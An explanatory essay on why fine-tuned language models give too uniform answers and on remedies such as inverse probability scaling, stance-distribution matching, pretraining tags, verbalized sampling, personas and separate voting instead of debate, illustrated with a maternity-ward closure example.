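*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a training method for tasks with many correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces common answers more than rarer ones that earn the same reward, because the common answers appear in more of the sampled attempts. The method, inverse probability scaling, divides each attempt's reward by the share of attempts that gave the same answer.

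Suppose a model makes 16 correct attempts at a problem, 12 by method A and 4 by method B. If each attempt gets a reward of 1, the total is 12 for A and 4 for B. Dividing each reward by its method's share of the attempts gives 1/0.75, or 1.33, per A attempt and 1/0.25, or 4, per B attempt, so the total for each method is 16. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 still gets 0. In theory, training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward.

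The test used puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers, and the table shows what share of them each trained model found. The baseline, GRPO, is a common algorithm that trains a model by comparing the rewards of several attempts at one request.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit a set of experiments | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that match a view from above | 32% | 90% |
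| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 61% |

In a drug-design task with 10,000 evaluations, scaling raised the number of different molecules above a strict quality threshold from 418 to 1,580.

The method depends on recognising when two answers are the same. If a model writes 16 essays and the software compares them word for word, each one counts as unique, so every reward grows by the same factor and the scaling has no effect. Someone would first have to group the essays by idea. The method also needs enough attempts to estimate how common an answer is. With groups of four attempts, it recovered 18 percent of the valid answers on the causal puzzles, hardly more than GRPO without scaling.

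### Holding perspectives to a target

Opinion questions have no answer key, so Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear. Let p be the mix of perspectives in a model's answers and q the target mix. The objective becomes

E_π[r(y)] − b KL(π‖π₀) − c KL(p‖q)

where c sets the penalty for missing the target. If ordinary training would produce the mix p₁, the best mix is now

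p*(s) ∝ p₁(s)^(b/(b+c)) q(s)^(c/(b+c))

for each perspective s. In the same example, with b = 0.1, a target of 60 to 40 would bring A down from 98 percent to 90 percent with c = 0.1 and to 68 percent with c = 1. The researchers also prove that the new term changes only how often each perspective appears. Among the replies that express one perspective, the proportions stay as ordinary training would leave them. A model could therefore argue both sides of a question and still give the same speech for each side every time.

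The practical version, stance-distribution matching, has four steps:

1. An AI judge decides whether a prompt concerns the chosen dimension, such as individualism against collectivism.
2. The model writes eight replies, and a judge places each on a scale from 1 to 7 between the two sides.
3. The software compares the target with the positions of roughly the last 256 replies.
4. Each reply earns the logarithm of its position's target share divided by its recent share. If the target for a position is 25 percent and only 10 percent of recent replies took it, the next one to do so earns 0.92. If 40 percent took it, the next one loses 0.47.

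Dierking and colleagues tried this twice on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each time rewarding one side of a different dimension. In the first run, divergence from the target mix of attitudes to hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24, while the rewarded side of the other dimension rose from 43 to 97 percent. In the second, divergence on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The same judge guided the training and scored the results, so they partly show that the model learned to satisfy that judge.

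The third step pools replies across questions, so a model could meet the target by always taking the individualist side on holidays and the collectivist side on housework. Dierking and colleagues consider a pooled target more natural because users mostly need the perspectives to appear across a range of questions. But it does not restore variety on any particular question. Someone who asked such a model about housework five times would get the same side each time.

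### Keeping the range of the training text

Pretraining data includes stories set almost everywhere, but fine-tuning examples cover far fewer settings. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it. During pretraining, short tags before each passage list details such as its topic, location and characters. The fine-tuning examples also carry tags, but the model is not trained to predict them at this stage, so it learns how to write a good reply without learning the examples' narrow choice of subjects. In use, the model first writes a set of tags and then a reply that fits them.

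Given a prompt for a story beginning "Once upon a time", a model with ordinary fine-tuning wrote about a girl called Alice in a tiny cottage, while a model trained with tags wrote "Baghdad" as the location and started its story from there. On a measure of how much stories varied in genre, location and other features, the base model scored 8.56, the ordinary fine-tuned model 6.88 and the tagged model 8.30, so training with tags recovered about 85 percent of the variety lost in ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 62.3 percent with tags and 62.4 percent without. The largest models had 2.5 billion parameters.

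Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model with tags helped little if its pretraining had not included them. An existing assistant would therefore need new pretraining, which is by far the most expensive stage. The method works best for fiction and brainstorming, because the tags describe subject matter. Tags for proof strategies might make it useful for mathematics too, but the researchers haven't tried them.

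### Training on people's answers

Fine-tuning on people's answers can also bring the variety of a model's answers closer to the human level, and results from Skobelev and colleagues suggest that this takes about 3,000 survey answers. Beyond that number, all 12 combinations of four models and three surveys had a median matching ratio within 10 percent of the human level. Smaller datasets could move a model further from that level. One Qwen model that began close to human variety reached a ratio of 2.22 on an American survey before it recovered.

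This remedy suits simulated surveys, where the population is known and its answers are available. It also gives the model information it may not have had, which a change to the reward formula does not.

### Why a higher temperature does little

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy but one of the weakest, because it only rescales the trained model's probabilities. In the earlier example, typicality bias raised oak from 60 to 99 percent. A temperature of 2 lowers it only to 91 percent. Restoring the original 60 percent would take a temperature of 6.7, and that setting would apply to every other word the model writes.

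A small risk at each token adds up over a long reply. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance that any given token is unsuitable from 0.1 to 1 percent. The chance that a 200-token reply contains no unsuitable tokens then falls from 82 to 13 percent. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 began a story about a doctor sensibly but ended it in fragments of computer code.

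Temperature can also change which reply is most likely. Suppose a model begins with "The" 70 percent of the time and "My" 30 percent. "The" has two possible continuations, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and "My" has only one. The three complete replies then have probabilities of 42, 28 and 30 percent. A temperature of 2, applied to each choice, changes these to 33, 27 and 40 percent, so the "My" reply becomes the most likely only because it involves fewer choices. Soft Preference Learning in effect applies a temperature to whole replies, which preserves their order, and the first reply remains the most likely at 38 percent.

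### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt can ask for a set of answers instead of one. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes, with a probability for each, and then draws one according to those probabilities. This adds variety because the most typical reply to such a request is a list of different jokes, rather than the one joke that is the most typical reply to "tell me a joke". In creative writing, the method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from direct requests. The model generates the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each joke.

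Springer and colleagues tested a simpler version, without probabilities, on Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters. Asking for several stories in one conversation increased variety but didn't restore it to the base models' level. Lists may also do little to make different models' answers differ from each other. In the One-Word Census, models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the second most common, so five assistants could easily produce similar lists.

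A general request for variety does harm when a question has one answer. Jain and colleagues found that higher temperatures and prompts asking for "different" responses produced an average of about two distinct answers in five replies to such questions. In their method, the model first assigns the request to one of eight categories. An added instruction then asks for the kind of difference that suits the category, such as another strategy for a mathematics problem.

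They tested this on 344 prompts and five models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to one answer on single-answer questions, used two or three different strategies on mathematics problems, and varied more on open-ended requests than on general prompts. Judges using a checklist for each task found little loss of quality. The judges were language models and applied the same definitions of variety as the prompts, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

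The method also depends on sorting requests correctly. The commercial models chose the right category about 85 percent of the time and the open-weight models about half the time. A model that mistakes a factual question for a request for opinions could give varied answers to it, which the method is supposed to prevent.

### Assigned personas

Telling one copy of a model to answer as a farmer and another as an economist is a popular way to build a panel. This can change the substance of the answers, but often by less than one would expect from such different roles. For example, when GPT-4 was asked to review books in the style of a named person, nearly all of its reviews were still positive.

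Describing a value in the prompt seems to work better than naming a group. When prompts described values such as individual autonomy, Dierking and colleagues' starting model took the side that matched the value on 88 percent of everyday dilemmas. When prompts named very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, it matched both groups' majority views on only 46 percent of political survey questions. The two tests also used different questions, so the comparison is rough. A user who wants an answer that puts jobs first will probably do better by saying so than by asking for a businessman's view.

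Personas also give answers that are too uniform, so sampling one persona ten times is a poor substitute for asking ten members of the group it represents. Skobelev and colleagues prompted models with each respondent's demographic group and compared their answers with those of real people in the same group. Before fine-tuning, in three of the four models, two answers from the same persona matched much more often than two people's answers did.

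Developers can train models to play personas more faithfully. After one-sided training on the political questions, Dierking and colleagues' model could take both groups' sides on 31 percent of them, down from 46 percent before that training. Further training on which answer belongs to which group raised this to 66 percent without changing the model's default answers much.

### Discussion and conformity

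As with forecasting teams, other panels can better preserve the differences they already have if members answer separately and their errors have a low correlation. Discussion afterward can still remove disagreement without correcting any errors.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two parts of a typical debate between models, the exchange of arguments and the majority vote at the end. Across seven language benchmarks, voting alone accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate. They also proved that, in their mathematical model of debate, the expected chance of a correct answer stays the same from round to round.

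Discussion can turn a correct majority into a wrong consensus. For example, three of five systems start with the right answer, and in each round every system copies the answer of a randomly chosen member. The expected number of right answers stays at three. If the rounds continue until all five agree, they settle on the right answer 60 percent of the time, whereas a majority vote at the start would have been right. If only two had started with the right answer, the vote would have been wrong, but discussion would have reached the right answer 40 percent of the time. Discussion reliably helps only if something makes systems more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones.

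In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield had models of different abilities debate one another. Accuracy sometimes fell over the rounds, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often gave up correct answers after reading a peer's faulty reasoning. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but the experiment shows why unanimity after a debate is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

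A safer procedure lets systems exchange sources and specific objections, but not verdicts or vote counts. A system that revises its answer has to name the error or new fact that changed it. The final report gives the votes before and after the exchange and includes a minority report with the reasons of any system that still disagrees. This takes little extra work and lets a reader distinguish a panel that corrected a mistake from one whose members simply conformed.

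### Five systems and a maternity ward

Suppose a health authority asks five AI systems whether to close a small maternity ward and send patients to a larger hospital 40 kilometres away. All five recommend closing it and cite studies in which larger wards had better results. Snow blocks the road for about ten days each winter, which would change the recommendation, but none of the systems has any record of this.

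| Remedy | What it changes | What happens to the missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | The wording, and perhaps one vote at random | Still missing |
| Several answers with probabilities | Each system also lists keeping the ward or staffing it with midwives | Still missing |
| Personas | A pregnant farmer objects to the long journey | A guess about snow, at best |
| More weight on entropy, or a target mix | "Keep it open" appears more often | Still missing |
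| Separate answers and a minority report | Any early dissent survives | Still missing if nobody dissented |
| Fine-tuning on residents' answers | Local priorities enter the replies | May appear, if residents mention it |
| A member with access to road records | One system has different evidence | Found, if that system checks |

Inverse probability scaling isn't in the table because no automatic check can determine which recommendation is correct. Tags might lead the systems to discuss travel as well as safety, but wouldn't give them any information about the snow.

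Most of these remedies improve the discussion of values. The authority would hear the arguments for both a local service and a larger ward, and could weigh them openly. But collecting more answers helps reveal the road closures only if at least one system might know about them. If each of the five systems had an independent 30 percent chance of mentioning the closures, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one did. If none of them has the information, asking each one twenty times won't help.

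The authority can still look for missing information by asking each system which local facts would reverse its recommendation, and then checking those facts itself. A system that was not given the road records may still answer that the plan depends on the road staying open. A midwife on the panel would probably have mentioned the snow at once, which is another reason to include both people and models.

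### Variety made to order

Disagreement produced by a prompt or a formula is sometimes just noise, even when it comes with reasons. A persona told to oppose the closure will produce an argument whether or not it has a good one, and five such arguments don't make the closure any more doubtful. Counting votes from assigned positions is therefore a mistake.

The arguments can still be useful if someone checks them. A claim about travel times is true or false regardless of why the model made it, just as a defence lawyer's point can be sound even though the client paid for it. Checking is simpler for forecasts and other tasks with known outcomes, because the organisation can compare the varied panel with the same number of ordinary runs on past questions and drop the panel if its combined answer is no better.

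### Who sets the target

To use stance-distribution matching, someone must decide how often each view should appear. Dierking and colleagues leave that choice open. Both of their test targets gave no weight to the middle of the scale, so a fall in neutral replies from 24 to 14 percent in the second run counted as progress, although a balanced reply is often the best one to an everyday dilemma.

Developers can't avoid choosing a mix by leaving out the target, because ordinary training also produces one, which depends on the raters, the starting model and the value of b. That doesn't give developers the authority to pick a better mix. A target is easiest to justify when the task supplies it, as a survey of a named population does. For a general assistant, a single reply that sets out the main views avoids much of the problem, because nobody has to decide how many users should hear only one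 side. If a developer does use a target, publishing it would at least give the people it claims to represent a chance to object.

### What variety costs

Businesses have good reason to want predictable systems, for example when a pharmacist asks for a safe dose. Several of these remedies make the first answer worse. Soft Preference Learning did worse than plain DPO on easy problems, and general requests for variety produced wrong answers to factual questions.

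A system loses less accuracy when it varies only what the task leaves open, as Jain and colleagues' method tries to do. Tagging had almost no effect on accuracy in Springer and colleagues' small models. A developer can also keep a narrow, reliable default and offer a separate setting that returns several different answers. This setting suits a designer looking for ideas or a programmer whose software can test every attempt, but it is harder to justify when nobody can tell the good answers from the bad. Someone who receives five conflicting diagnoses and has no way to test them may be worse off than with only the most likely one, unless the conflict persuades them to see a doctor.
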